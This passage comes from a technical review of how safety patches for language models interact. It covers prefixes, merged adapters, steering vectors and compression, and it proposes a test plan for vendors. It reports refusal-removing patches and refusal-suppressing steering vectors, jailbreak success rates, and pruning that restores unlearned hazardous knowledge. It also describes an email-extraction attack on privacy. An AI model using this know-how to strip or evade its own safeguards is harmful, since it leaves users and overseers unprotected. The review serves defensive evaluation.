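| Toxicity, then bias | 0% | 0.056 | 0.477 |
| Bias, then toxicity | 0% | 0.280 | 0.659 |
| One prefix trained on both | 1.6% | 0.124 | 0.252 |

The toxic rates can't show whether the prefixes interfere with each other. The bias prefix alone already brought the rate to zero, so the rate could have stayed there even if the toxicity prefix had stopped working completely.

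The bias scores are more informative, and they depend heavily on the order of the prefixes. The pair kept about 86% of the bias prefix's reduction in gendered sentences when the toxicity prefix came first, but only 18% when the bias prefix came first. The loss is even clearer in the gap in next-word probabilities, which either prefix alone reduced from 0.70 to below 0.50. With the bias prefix first, the two together reduced it only to 0.66.

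In both orders, the share of gendered sentences was close to what the prefix nearest the request produced alone. With the bias prefix nearest, the share was 0.056, compared with 0.008 for that prefix alone. With the toxicity prefix nearest, it was 0.280, compared with 0.304 alone. The nearest prefix also sits directly before the request, as it did in training, although the other prefix now comes before it. A vendor could try putting the more important patch last, but two patches on one model are too little evidence for a rule.

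*MOSAIC* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested separately trained prefixes more directly. In the main tests, each prefix consists of only two or five learned vectors, called control tokens. Each prefix makes a model refuse requests about one subject that may be unsuitable for some users, especially minors: addiction, alcohol, betting, horror or sex. Ordinary chat models answer these requests, so a refusal shows that the tokens are working. To block two subjects, an operator puts both prefixes in front of the request.

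With five tokens for a single subject, Llama-3.1-8B refused 99.8% of the requests it should have refused. Activating separately trained sets of tokens together lowered the refusal rate to around 50% with two sets and 33% with three. The paper presents these percentages as a gap that widens with the number of sets, but a widening gap could not go from 50 to 33, so they are almost certainly refusal rates. Sets trained in combination reached refusal rates of 99.8% and 100%.

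We would expect rates of one half and one third if a single set worked and the others did nothing. Peng and colleagues also propose this, suggesting that one token may dominate while others are suppressed. This explanation also fits the order effect in the toxicity and bias experiment, where the prefix nearest the request largely determined the bias score.

The result is surprising because all the sets train the model to give the same fixed refusal, only for different subjects. But each set's training also includes requests that the model should still answer. If a set for alcohol learns to keep the model answering requests about everything else, including betting, it may work against the set for betting. A patch trained not to affect other subjects may therefore still interfere with the patches for those subjects.

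### Merging weight updates

Adapters and other changes to the weights can be combined with more care than a plain sum allows. Let Δ₁, Δ₂ and so on be the changes that separate training runs made to the base weights θ₀. Task arithmetic adds them with a common scaling factor:

θ = θ₀ + λ(Δ₁ + Δ₂ + …)

With λ = 1 this is the plain sum, and with two updates and λ = 0.5 it is the average. A smaller λ weakens the conflicts between patches, but it also weakens the patches.

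TIES-Merging first sets the smallest changes in each update to zero. Then, for each weight, it checks whether the remaining positive or negative changes have the larger total, discards those with the other sign and averages the rest. Suppose three updates would change one weight by +0.9, −0.3 and +0.05. TIES drops 0.05 as too small, chooses the positive sign because 0.9 outweighs 0.3, and changes the weight by 0.9. Adding the three updates would have changed it by 0.65. TIES thus prevents opposing changes from cancelling within a single weight, but it does so here by discarding the second update's change to that weight.

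In *Towards Comprehensive Post Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Safety Patching*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2024) applied these rules to two patches much like the opposing adapters in the rank-one example. They trained LLaMA-2-7B-Chat in two ways on the same set of harmful questions and answers. One run made the harmful answers less likely, which gave a safety patch. The other made them more likely, which removed the model's habit of refusing and gave a patch against over-refusal. Each patch was the full difference between the trained and original weights, so these early patches were as large as the model.

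Their own method, SafePatching, tries to keep the two patches in different weights. It works in three steps:

1. It scores the importance of each weight in a patch by multiplying the weight by the gradient of the loss and taking the absolute value.
2. It keeps the weights that rank near the top for the safety patch but not for the over-refusal patch, and fills up both patches with randomly chosen weights until each retains a fraction p of its entries.
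3. It adds the thinned patches to the model as θ₀ + (αP₁ + βP₂)/p, where α and β set their strengths and the division by p makes up for the entries it dropped.

The table gives attack success on harmful requests that were not in the training data, averaged over four kinds of jailbreak. XSTest and OKTest contain harmless requests with alarming words, such as one about how to kill a Python process.

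| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | Attack success | Refusals on XSTest | Refusals on OKTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 21.0% | 8.0% | 4.7% |
| Safety patch alone | 7.0% | 10.7% | 12.8% |
| Over-refusal patch alone | 86.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 14.0% | 9.7% | 10.0% |
| Task arithmetic | 7.5% | 7.3% | 8.4% |
| TIES | 11.0% | 7.7% | 6.0% |
| SafePatching | 7.5% | 3.3% | 2.3% |

Combining the two patches by task arithmetic kept nearly all of the safety patch's benefit, so the patches did not simply cancel. SafePatching's added benefit was a lower rate of needless refusals. Separating the weights seems to matter, since the benefit shrank when Zhao and colleagues used the weights that were important to both patches. Attack success was then 10.3%, and the model refused 6.7% of the XSTest requests. The weights important for safety were mostly in the feed-forward parts of the middle layers, and those important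 for over-refusal were mostly in the attention parts of the lower layers.

Other rules for combining patches can produce a model that behaves almost as if it had only one of them. Fisher merging, which weights each parameter by an estimate of its importance, gave an attack success rate of 76% and no needless refusals, almost the same as the over-refusal patch alone.

SafePatching shows that two patches can be merged successfully, but it is weak evidence that a customer could combine patches from unrelated vendors. One team made both patches from the same data, had access to both when choosing which weights to keep, and adjusted α and β for each base model. Adding a third patch would require making these choices again.

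### Merging adapters from strangers

In *Audit Before You Merge*, Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026) took four adapters for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that unrelated people had published on a public hub, and merged all four into the model. The adapters were trained for mathematics, programming, general language tasks and medicine. This is closer to the position of a customer who collects patches from several vendors, but these adapters teach skills rather than safety, so the experiment mainly shows how well the base model's own abilities survive. GSM8K is a set of 1,319 mathematical word problems.

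| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | GSM8K | HumanEval | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adapters | 0.707 | 0.628 | 0.154 |
| Plain sum of four | 0.603 | 0.445 | 0.142 |
| Task arithmetic, λ = 0.5 | 0.705 | 0.561 | 0.170 |
| TIES | 0.712 | 0.543 | 0.172 |

Adding the adapters together in a plain sum lowered the GSM8K score by about 10 points and the programming score by about 18. The GSM8K loss is close to the total of the adapters' separate effects, which suggests that interference between them contributed little to it. On its own, the mathematics adapter lowered the score by 4.7 points, the language adapter by 5.3 and the programming adapter by 2.2, while the medical adapter raised it by 1.6. These changes add up to a loss of 10.6 points, and the merged model lost 10.4.

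If this holds for safety patches, a vendor could predict much of the damage by testing each patch alone, and many patches together could degrade a model even if no two of them conflict. But it does not always hold. On Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, the separate effects of two adapters add up to a loss of 10.4 points, but the merged model lost only 5.1.

Halving every update removed almost the whole loss on GSM8K. If the loss scaled linearly with the updates, half of it would have remained. This is weaker evidence for task arithmetic than it appears, because a merge can score well on this test by staying close to the base model. None of the four adapters clearly improved the GSM8K score, and cancelling all of them would have given the base model's score of 0.707. A safety patch is meant to change the model's behaviour, so a vendor needs to know how much of that change remains at half strength.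 The closest test of this here is MATH-500, where the mathematics adapter alone scored 0.164 and the merged model 0.170. Both scores are within the margin of error of the base model's 0.154, so they do not show how much of an adapter's effect remains after merging.

The adapters also differed greatly in size. The total norm of the mathematics update, which measures how far it moves the weights, was 16.6, compared with 1.1 to 1.7 for the other three. In a plain sum, the largest update has the most influence, even if it is not the most important. Aharon and colleagues used 200 practice problems to search for the best coefficient for each adapter, and the best combination they found subtracted half of the mathematics adapter. On the full test, this raised the GSM8K score from 0.603 to 0.672, still below the score from halving every adapter. Vendors of safety patches would have the same problem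 unless they agreed on a common scale.

No choice of merging rule could repair the damage done by a defective adapter. The researchers' original set of four included two faulty adapters, which they later replaced with the programming and medical ones. One hardly changed the weights. The hub listed the other as an adapter for Llama 3.1, but its configuration file gave Llama 3 as the base model.

| Adapters in the plain sum | GSM8K | Loss from 0.707 |
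|---|---|---|
| Four sound adapters, repeat run | 0.615 | 9.2 points |
| The same four and the inert adapter | 0.612 | 9.5 points |
| The same four and the adapter for Llama 3 | 0.381 | 32.6 points |
| Original four, including both faulty adapters | 0.491 | 21.6 points |

The original set lost more than twice as much as the sound set, and nearly all of the difference came from one adapter. Adding that adapter to the four sound adapters more than tripled the loss.

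The faulty adapter loaded without an error because the two versions of Llama have the same architecture. It also passed a behavioural check on ten short prompts, where it shifted the model's next-token probabilities by a KL divergence of 0.10, less than the 0.42 of the mathematics adapter, which was sound. Only comparing the declared base model with the actual one revealed the fault. This comparison would be simple to automate for safety patches if vendors truthfully recorded the exact base version.

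Such mismatches are common. Aharon and colleagues drew 80 more adapters at random from hub searches for the Llama and Mistral models, and only six passed both the base-model check and a check that they noticeably changed the model's weights. Most of the failures were adapters made for another version of the model, and they may work well on that version. But a customer who searches by the model's name could install them on the wrong one.

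The researchers also tried to remove overlap by deleting, before adding each update, the part that wrote to output directions already used by earlier updates. In the rank-one example, this would make b₂ perpendicular to b₁, so the second adapter could no longer cancel the first within that layer. The GSM8K score rose only from 0.615 to 0.635, leaving most of the loss, as one would expect if the loss came mainly from each adapter's own side effects or from interactions in later layers that the projection does not touch.

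### Adding steering vectors

Steering vectors can also each be applied at a different layer. Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) used this to combine vectors without any training in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*. They computed separate vectors to change the language of an answer, shorten answers and suppress refusal, for Llama 3.1 8B and 70B and Qwen2.5 14B and 32B.

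The researchers first tried each vector alone at four layers and five strengths. The language vector worked best in earlier layers and almost never worked at the latest layer tested, whatever its strength. The other two worked best in the middle layers. The researchers then added the vectors in pairs, each at the layer and strength that had worked well for it alone. Both effects appeared together, and adding all three vectors partly worked.

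Earlier experiments had mixed results. Van der Weij and colleagues, for example, summed several vectors for safety-related behaviours and found that they interfered with one another. A summed vector has to be applied at one layer, which may be the wrong layer for some of the vectors in it. Kang and colleagues argue that poorly chosen layers and strengths may explain why simple addition has seemed unreliable.

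They also found that their vectors were nearly perpendicular, and that combinations became less reliable as the cosine between two vectors rose, as it did for language and conciseness in later layers. Small cosines are common in spaces this large. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in magnitude. Related behaviours are harder to combine, and two safety patches are likely to be more closely related than a change of language and a suppression of refusal.

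These tests measured whether each vector had its intended effect and whether the answers stayed relevant. They did not measure harm to behaviours that neither vector was meant to change, such as the rise in attack success that Li and colleagues found with their self-awareness vector.

Vectors that combine well can still weaken refusal, because two vectors can be perpendicular to each other and both point partly away from the refusal direction. For example, if the refusal direction is (1, 0), the vectors v₁ = (−0.6, 0.8) and v₂ = (−0.8, −0.6) have a dot product of zero, so they would pass a test for overlap with each other. At strength 1, however, they reduce the component along the refusal direction by 0.6 and 0.8, or by 1.4 together.

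Small overlaps can build up in the same way. Ten perpendicular vectors of equal strength, each with a cosine of −0.1 to the refusal direction, would together push against refusal as hard as one vector of the same strength pointing directly away from it. Each might pass a safety test alone, so a vendor would have to retest the combination on harmful requests whenever it adds a vector, even one unrelated to safety.

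## Measuring whether a new defence weakens an old one

A vendor cannot identify which patch is at fault from a single score for a combination. If a model with a toxicity patch and a bias patch writes toxic text on 20% of prompts, the toxicity patch may have done no better on its own, or the bias patch may have weakened it. To tell these cases apart, the vendor has to measure the same risk at several stages and compare the results.

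### Order-free error and order sensitivity

Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024), in *Composable Interventions for Language Models*, proposed two measures for a pair of changes to the same model. Let κ be a score from 0 to 1 for the aim of change A, such as the share of facts that an editing method rewrites correctly. Let κ_AB be that score when A comes before B, and κ_BA the score when B comes first. Then

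order-free error = 1 − max(κ_AB, κ_BA)

order sensitivity = |κ_AB − κ_BA|

Lower values are better for both measures. When a change comes in several strengths, the researchers plot the two scores against strength. The first measure is then the area above the higher curve, and the second is the area between the curves.

The paper's formula for order-free error has a minimum where the one above has a maximum, but the paper's text describes the maximum and its results match that description. One experiment on Llama-3 8B combined MEMIT, which rewrites facts stored in a model's weights, with Wanda, which prunes a model by setting its less important weights to zero. With a quarter of the weights pruned, 70% of the edits succeeded when editing came first and 95% when pruning came first. The reported order-free error is 0.05, which is 1 − 0.95. The minimum would have given 0.30.

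The maximum suits an operator who can choose the better order. A vendor whose customers install patches in any order needs the worse result, which is the sum of the two measures. Here that is 0.05 + 0.24 = 0.29.

Order-free error includes both interference and a method's own weakness. MEMIT succeeded on 89% of edits when applied alone, so its error would be 0.11 even without interference. To measure interference, the vendor also needs to know how well the first change worked before the second was applied.

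### The Relative Regression Rate

Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses at Odds*, use that earlier result as their yardstick. Their test framework, ConflictEval, starts from a model M₀, applies a first defence to get M₁, and then applies a second defence to M₁ to get M₂. If S(M) is the model's score on the first defence's target risk, with higher scores meaning more risk, the Relative Regression Rate is

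RRR = [S(M₂) − S(M₁)] / [S(M₀) − S(M₁)]

The rate is the share of the first defence's reduction in risk that the second defence reverses. At 0 the first defence is intact, and at 1 the risk is back at its original level. A negative rate means that the second defence reduced the first risk further. The researchers count a defence conflict when the rate is positive and the second defence has lowered its own target risk.

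On Llama-3.2-1B, for example, safety training with DPO lowered attack success from 0.6535 to 0.4670, a reduction of 0.1865. Training the model to forget certain private facts then raised attack success by 0.0425, to 0.5095. Unlearning therefore reversed about 23% of DPO's reduction (0.0425 / 0.1865 = 0.228), which meant about 17 more harmful answers to the 404 harmful requests in the test.

A vendor should read the rate together with the raw scores, because a moderate rate can hide a serious failure when the first defence was very strong. On Qwen2.5-7B, one safety defence cut attack success from 68% to 0.6%, and a later bias defence raised it to 29%. The rate is only 0.42, even though the model went from almost safe to answering more than a quarter of harmful requests. The highest rate in the study, 0.80, came from a pair of defences on Gemma-2-2B, where the first had achieved little and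 the second raised attack success from 41% to 54%.

The rate also does not measure whether an old defence stops a new one from working. On Qwen2.5-7B, unlearning alone cut the privacy risk score from 0.84 to 0.03. After DPO, the same unlearning procedure cut it only from 0.817 to 0.815. The rate for this pair is −0.06, which looks good because DPO's protection survived. A failed training run could explain the small change in privacy risk, but the customer would still lack a privacy defence. A vendor can detect such cases by dividing the new defence's gain on the patched model by its gain on the unpatched one, which gives a ratio of about 0.002 here.

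### Conflicts among 144 ordered pairs

ConflictEval covers six defences, two for each of three risks:

| Risk | Defences | How the researchers score the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | DPO; continuous adversarial training (CAT), which perturbs the embedded request while the model learns to answer safely | Attack success on 404 requests |
| Privacy | Negative preference optimisation (NPO), which makes the private answers less likely; representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which scrambles the activations they produce | How much of a private answer's ending the model predicts exactly |
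| Bias | Unbias, which unlearns stereotypes; task-vector editing, which subtracts a bias-related update from the weights | Distance from an even preference between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences |

The researchers first taught every model the private facts, which concern invented authors, so that there would be something to forget. They then applied the defences in pairs, following each defence with one of the four that target a different risk, which gives 24 ordered pairs per model. They used six models, a smaller and a larger one from each of the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with names indicating 1 to 8 billion parameters. Of the 144 ordered pairs across all six models, 57 were conflicts.

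| Risk treated first | Ordered pairs | Conflicts | Conflicts with a rate above 0.1 | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 48 | 30 | 20 | 0.72 |
| Harmful requests | 48 | 18 | 10 | 0.80 |
| Privacy | 48 | 9 | 1 | 0.13 |

The researchers trained each pair only once, so nobody knows how many of these conflicts would recur with a different random seed. The 26 conflicts with rates below 0.1 are the most doubtful. Most pairs did not conflict, and in 81 pairs the second defence reduced the first risk further, by a little or a lot.

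Privacy protection probably lasted because the later training data did not contain the forgotten facts, so the model could not relearn them. Further training of any kind may even have weakened any remaining traces of them.

Most of the severe damage to bias protection came from one defence. CAT weakened the earlier bias defence in all 12 of its pairs, with rates from 0.19 to 0.72. Yet CAT hardly affects bias in a model that nobody has debiased. Across the six models, CAT alone changed the bias score by less than 0.04 in either direction. On Llama-3-8B the scores were:

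| Llama-3-8B | Bias score |
|---|---|
| No defence | 0.342 |
| CAT | 0.364 |
| Unbias | 0.093 |
| Unbias, then CAT | 0.273 |

A vendor who tested CAT only on the original model would have found almost no effect on bias and might have approved it for use with a bias patch. CAT seems to undo the debiasing rather than add a bias of its own. The size of CAT's update may matter more than its purpose, since its learning rate was at least ten times that of any other defence in the study.

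The names of two defences are not enough to predict a conflict, because results changed with the order, the model and the exact method:

| Model | First defence | Second defence | RRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | DPO | RMU | 0.310 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | RMU | DPO | −0.058 |
| Gemma-2-2B | DPO | NPO | 0.697 |
| Gemma-7B | DPO | NPO | −0.314 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | DPO | NPO | 0.228 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | CAT | NPO | −0.101 |

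The two Gemma models differ in generation as well as size, so the contrast between their results cannot be attributed to scale. Whatever the cause, a vendor's compatibility test on one base model does not cover another.

### Side effects on risks that nobody was treating

A new patch can also raise a risk for which the model has no patch. Meng, Cong and colleagues (2025) looked for such effects in *One Risk Down, Another Up* using CrossRiskEval, a framework that applies one defence at a time and measures the risks it does not target. They examined 32 defended models. They trained 18 themselves, using six defences on Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. The defences' developers had released the other 14, which had 7 to 13 billion parameters.

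Each model had six scores for risks its defence did not target. The researchers excluded 26 of the 192 comparisons because both the starting risk and the change were very small. Of the remaining 166 comparisons, 128 (77.1%) showed a statistically significant change.

| Defended models | Comparisons | Risk rose | Risk fell | No significant change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained by the researchers | 97 | 42 | 37 | 18 |
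| Released by others | 69 | 41 | 8 | 20 |

The 77.1% figure measures how often a defence changed something else, not how often it did serious harm. Each comparison used five runs of the same trained model with different random seeds for generating text, so the test can distinguish a change from sampling randomness but not from variation between training runs. Many released models also gave the same score in all five runs, to three decimal places, so even a tiny difference could count as statistically significant.

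Some of the changes were large. Gemma-2-2B answered 2% of requests for private information before safety training with a method called Safe Unlearning, and 31% afterwards. Llama-3.2-1B failed to refuse 37% of requests for help with illegal acts before privacy unlearning with NPO, and 50% afterwards.

Other side effects appeared only under a stronger test. Mistral-7B refused every direct request for private information before and after Safe Unlearning. The researchers then tried an extraction attack, prompting the model to complete a named person's email address from a public collection of company emails. The attack succeeded in 34% of cases before the defence and 54% after it. A vendor who tested only direct requests would have concluded that the patch had no effect on privacy.

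Any further training can disturb a model, so the researchers checked whether ordinary fine-tuning would cause the same harm. They trained comparison models for four of the affected models, using grade-school mathematics and the same learning rate, batch size and number of steps.

| Model and defence | Risk that rose | Before | After defence | After mathematics training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, NPO | Help with illegal acts | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
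| Llama-3.2-1B, Unbias | Departure from human privacy judgements | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Unbias | Departure from human privacy judgements | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Gemma-2-2B, task vector | Help with illegal acts | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.23 |

In two cases the mathematics training lowered the risk, so the defence seems to be responsible for the rise. In the other two, the mathematics training produced part of the rise. Its share was about a third on Gemma-2-2B. On Llama-3.2-1B it was half according to the scores in the table, but the paper's percentages imply less than a third. ConflictEval had no comparison of this kind, so some of its 57 conflicts may be damage that any second update would have caused.

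### Compression after patching

Companies often compress a model before deploying it, and compression can damage a defence even though it isn't meant to change the model's behaviour. Kolbeinsson and colleagues tested 417 combinations of compression, fact editing and unlearning, mostly on Llama-3 8B. They compressed models by pruning weights or by quantising them, which means storing each weight in fewer bits, such as 4 instead of 16.

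Two of their experiments resemble safety patching. In one, they used LoRA to change 50 facts at a time. In the other, they used RMU to remove hazardous knowledge about biology and computer security, then measured what remained with a multiple-choice test. The original model scored 0.58 on that test, and guessing would score 0.25. AWQ and GPTQ are two common ways to quantise a model.

| Llama-3 8B | LoRA edits that succeed (higher is better) | Hazardous knowledge after RMU (lower is better) |
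|---|---|---|
| No compression | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| Change, then AWQ at 4 bits | 0.91 | 0.29 |
| AWQ at 4 bits, then change | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| Change, then GPTQ at 4 bits | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| GPTQ at 4 bits, then change | 0.21 | 0.45 |

The choice of quantiser mattered more than the decision to quantise. AWQ did little harm whether it was applied before or after the LoRA edits, while GPTQ destroyed 42% of the edits when applied after them and prevented most of them when applied before. At 8 bits, GPTQ left the edits intact.

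Pruning could bring back knowledge that a model seemed to have lost. Gradient difference, an unlearning method that penalises correct predictions on hazardous text while preserving them on other text, lowered the hazardous-knowledge score to 0.26. Pruning 45% of the weights with Wanda then raised the score to 0.46, compared with 0.50 for a model pruned the same way without unlearning. Using SparseGPT, another pruning method, instead of Wanda raised the unlearned model's score only to 0.28.

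After LoRA editing and GPTQ compression to 4 bits, nearly half of the edits were lost, but the MMLU score fell only from 0.61 to 0.58, so general ability scores would not have revealed the damage. A vendor therefore has to repeat the safety tests on the compressed model that customers will run. Keeping an adapter separate protects its weights from rounding, but the quantised base model will still pass it slightly different activations, so the combination needs testing too.

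### Opposed shifts and shared neurons

Meng, Chen and colleagues investigated whether a second defence reverses the first one's shift in the model's activations. They first looked for a risk direction u at each layer. When the risk is harmful requests, u is the average activation on those requests minus the average on harmless ones, scaled to length 1. They kept a direction only if shifting the activations along it made the model favour risky text.

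They then tested whether the first defence relied on that direction. In the defended model, they reset the activations' component along u to its value before the defence and changed nothing else at that layer. If the model then became more likely to produce risky text, the shift along u had been part of the protection.

At the layers that passed this test, they measured the first defence's shift, a, and the second's, b, for each test input:

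a = u · [h(M₁) − h(M₀)]

b = u · [h(M₂) − h(M₁)]

For each activation, let a be the shift caused by the first defence and b the shift caused by the second. The researchers divide the sum of all products ab by the sum of all a². If the first defence moves an activation by −2 and the second moves it by +1, the result is −2 / 4 = −0.5, which means the second defence has undone half of the first shift.

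They calculated this ratio for 11 selected pairs. It was negative in all eight pairs where the first defence had weakened and positive in the three where it had not. On Llama-3.2-1B, the ratio was −1.69 for DPO followed by RMU, which conflicted, and +0.39 for the reverse order, which did not.

The size of the ratio did not predict the loss well. For DPO followed by NPO on Gemma-2-2B, the ratio was only −0.05, but the second defence reversed 70% of the first one's gain. For NPO followed by CAT on Qwen2.5-7B, the ratio was −1.32, but the loss was under 5%. Much of the damage in the Gemma model must have had another cause. The direction of the shift might still help a vendor decide which pairs to test first, if the pattern holds beyond 11 hand-picked cases. The best evidence that opposed shifts cause conflicts is that retraining six pairs with a penalty on such shifts removed nearly all of the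 loss.

Meng, Cong and colleagues looked at individual neurons in the feed-forward layers instead. For each of two risks, they ranked neurons by their influence on a token that signals the risk, such as "Sure" at the start of an answer to a harmful request. They kept the neurons near the top of both lists and raised and lowered each one's activation. For some of these neurons, the same change increased one risk and reduced the other. A defence that changes such a neuron to reduce its target risk will tend to increase the other.

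In seven chosen cases, the researchers found between 30 and 185 neurons of this kind. One case was the Llama-3.2-1B model that helped more often with illegal acts after privacy unlearning, which had raised the probability of the compliant token from 0.238 to 0.309. Returning 83 neurons to their original activations lowered it to 0.241, undoing 95% of the rise. Resetting equally large groups of other neurons from the same layers had no such effect.

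In the other cases where the defence had raised a second risk, the same procedure undid 22% to 84% of the rise, so these neurons are often only part of the cause. The test also measured one token's probability rather than whole answers. Still, the result suggests that better training data alone may not solve the problem. The researchers identified these neurons in the undefended models, so the potential for conflict existed before anyone applied a defence.

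Two changes may not need to be kept in separate layers. In their main experiments, Kolbeinsson and colleagues applied RMU to layer 3 and MEMIT to layers 4 to 8, and the two worked well together. They worked equally well when both changed the same layers. The two methods targeted unrelated knowledge, which may be why they did not interfere with each other.

### From altered weights to detachable patches

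Most of the defences in these three studies alter the model's weights, and the tests of pairs apply the second change to a model that already contains the first. The results therefore apply most directly to patches that a vendor trains one after another and merges into the model. They are weaker evidence about detachable patches, such as prefixes and separate adapters, which cannot overwrite another patch's parameters and which the vendor can remove if a conflict appears.

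Detachable patches can still conflict while they are running. A neuron that has opposite effects on bias and privacy will have them whether a prefix or a weight change alters its activation. Nobody has run a study on the scale of ConflictEval with detachable patches, so a vendor has to test its own patches for conflicts.

### A test plan for K patches

A vendor with K patches for one base model can start with these runs:

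1. Test the unpatched model and each patch alone.
2. Test every pair of patches, in both orders if order can matter.
3. Test all K patches together, in the order in which customers will run them.

Each run should test all K risks, plus over-refusal and general ability. Testing only the risks that the active patches target would miss the side effects that CrossRiskEval found. The tests for privacy and harmful requests should include attacks as well as direct questions.

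Prefixes placed end to end and patches trained in sequence need to be tested in both orders. For patches trained in sequence, this means training each pair twice. Separately trained adapters that the vendor adds together need only one test per pair, because the order of addition doesn't change the result.

There are K(K − 1)/2 pairs, or K(K − 1) if each pair has two orders. Counting the unpatched model, the totals are:

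| Runs | K = 5 | K = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Plan, order irrelevant | 17 | 57 |
| All subsets | 32 | 1,024 |
| Plan, pairs in both orders | 27 | 102 |
| All subsets in every order | 326 | 9,864,101 |

With five adapters, the plan saves only 15 runs, and a vendor may as well test all 32 subsets. With ten, it needs about 6% of the runs required to test every subset. An eleventh adapter would then add 12 runs: one with the new adapter alone, one with each of the ten existing adapters, and one with the full set. If the order in which adapters are combined matters, it would add 22.

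All the patches need to be tested together because tests of pairs can miss a larger loss. On the instruction-tuned Llama-3 8B, Kolbeinsson and colleagues found that 89% of MEMIT's edits succeeded when editing followed unlearning, and 94% when pruning followed editing. Adding the two shortfalls would predict about 83% for unlearning, editing and pruning in that order, but the measured figure was 75%.

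If the full set fails although every pair has passed, the vendor can retest it with each patch removed in turn, which takes K more runs. This should identify the patch responsible, if there is only one. Even if the full set passes, some combination of three or four patches may fail, so the vendor should also test the combinations that customers use most.

The tests need enough prompts to detect the losses that matter. By the usual formula for comparing two independent groups, a vendor needs roughly 430 prompts for each version of the model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in attack success from 5% to 10%. Using the same prompts for both versions can reduce that number.

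A large test plan will also produce false alarms. Ten patches make 45 pairs, and checking both patches' target risks in each pair takes 90 comparisons. If each comparison has a 5% chance of a false alarm, four or five pairs will seem to conflict when they do not. The vendor should repeat any apparent conflict with new prompts and, if possible, with patches trained from a different random seed. It should also replace the suspected patch with a dummy of the same size, trained on harmless data. If the dummy weakens the other patch just as much, that other patch is fragile, and changing the suspected patch's safety data is unlikely to help.

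## Whether safety can be separated from the rest of the model's weights

Much of this testing would be unnecessary if safety occupied its own directions in a model's weights. A vendor could then add or subtract a patch without changing how the model does arithmetic or writes code. If safety shares its directions with everything else, any patch may have side effects, and only tests can show how large they are. Researchers have found evidence for both views. Most have studied whether a patch affects the model's abilities, but a vendor with several patches also needs them not to interfere with one another.

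### Directions in a weight matrix

Singular value decomposition (SVD) factors a weight matrix as W = USVᵀ. The columns of V are perpendicular input directions, and the columns of U are perpendicular output directions. W maps each input direction to its matching output direction, scaled by the corresponding singular value on the diagonal of S.

Take a matrix W₀ with 5, 2 and 0.1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Its strong input directions are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). All combinations of these two form a plane, which is an example of a subspace. A direction is orthogonal to the plane if it is perpendicular to everything in it. Now add a rank-one patch, which contributes b(a·x) to the output:

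| Patch direction a | Cosine with the strongest direction | Added for x = (1, 1, 0) | Added for x = (1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1) | 0 | nothing | b |
| (0.6, 0, 0.8) | 0.6 | 0.6 b | 1.4 b |

If ordinary requests produce inputs in the plane and harmful ones produce inputs that also have a third coordinate, the patch with a = (0, 0, 1) changes the output only for harmful requests. But W₀ still uses the third direction weakly. Real weight matrices usually have hundreds or thousands of non-zero singular values, so a patch can avoid only the strongest directions.

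### Refusal adapters and the base model's main directions

Mou and colleagues use this geometry to explain why their refusal adapters cost so little general ability. They split an input into a part x₀ along the base model's main directions and a part x_Δ along the directions of the adapter's update ΔW:

(W₀ + ΔW)(x₀ + x_Δ) = W₀x₀ + ΔWx_Δ + W₀x_Δ + ΔWx₀

The last two terms are interference, and the researchers argue that both vanish when the two sets of directions are orthogonal. That holds exactly for ΔWx₀, the patch's effect on ordinary inputs. The other term, W₀x_Δ, vanishes only if the base matrix maps the adapter's directions to zero, and in the example above it would be 0.1.

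They first compared how much the adapter and full fine-tuning changed the weights of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The adapter changed them more in most layers, perhaps because its learning rate was ten times higher. It therefore does not preserve ability simply by changing the weights less.

They then measured how far the activations moved on 400 harmless and jailbreak requests. Compared with full fine-tuning on refusals, the adapter moved them less on harmless requests and more on jailbreaks.

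They also compared the eight strongest input directions of each update with the eight strongest of the matrix it changed. The largest cosine similarity between the two sets was typically below 0.1 for adapters and above 0.4 for full fine-tuning. On Llama-3.1-8B, they also trained one adapter on 4,000 finance examples and another on 4,000 programming examples. Both overlapped more with the base model's directions than the safety adapter did, and both damaged general ability more.

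The activation measurement is the best evidence of the three, because it uses real requests and does not depend on the assumption that ordinary inputs lie along the strongest directions. The cosines are weaker evidence, because a random update would be about as unrelated to the base model's main directions as the refusal adapter is. Eight directions are a small part of the 4,096 in most of Llama-3.1-8B's matrices, and random adapter directions would give a largest cosine of about 0.06 across all 224 matrices. Full fine-tuning's strong overlap with the main directions is the more unusual result.

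Directions unlike those of the base model can also do harm. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) studied Llama-2-7B and the smaller, older language model RoBERTa in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*. After LoRA training, the weight matrices contained strong new singular directions with low cosine similarity to every original one. Scaling down these "intruder dimensions" restored much of the model's fit to its original training text and only slightly reduced performance on the new task, so the new directions had caused forgetting. Intruder dimensions also accumulated when the researchers trained a model on one task after another.

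LoRA still forgot less than full fine-tuning in most cases, which agrees with Mou and colleagues. None of these adapters taught refusal, but the result shows that a low cosine does not guarantee harmlessness. For example, a vector spread evenly over 4,096 perpendicular directions has a cosine of only 0.016 with each of them, yet it lies entirely in the space they span.

### The search for a safety subspace

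In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for directions that affect only safety in five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They subtracted each pretrained model's weights from those of its aligned chat version and took the strongest singular directions of the difference as a candidate safety subspace.

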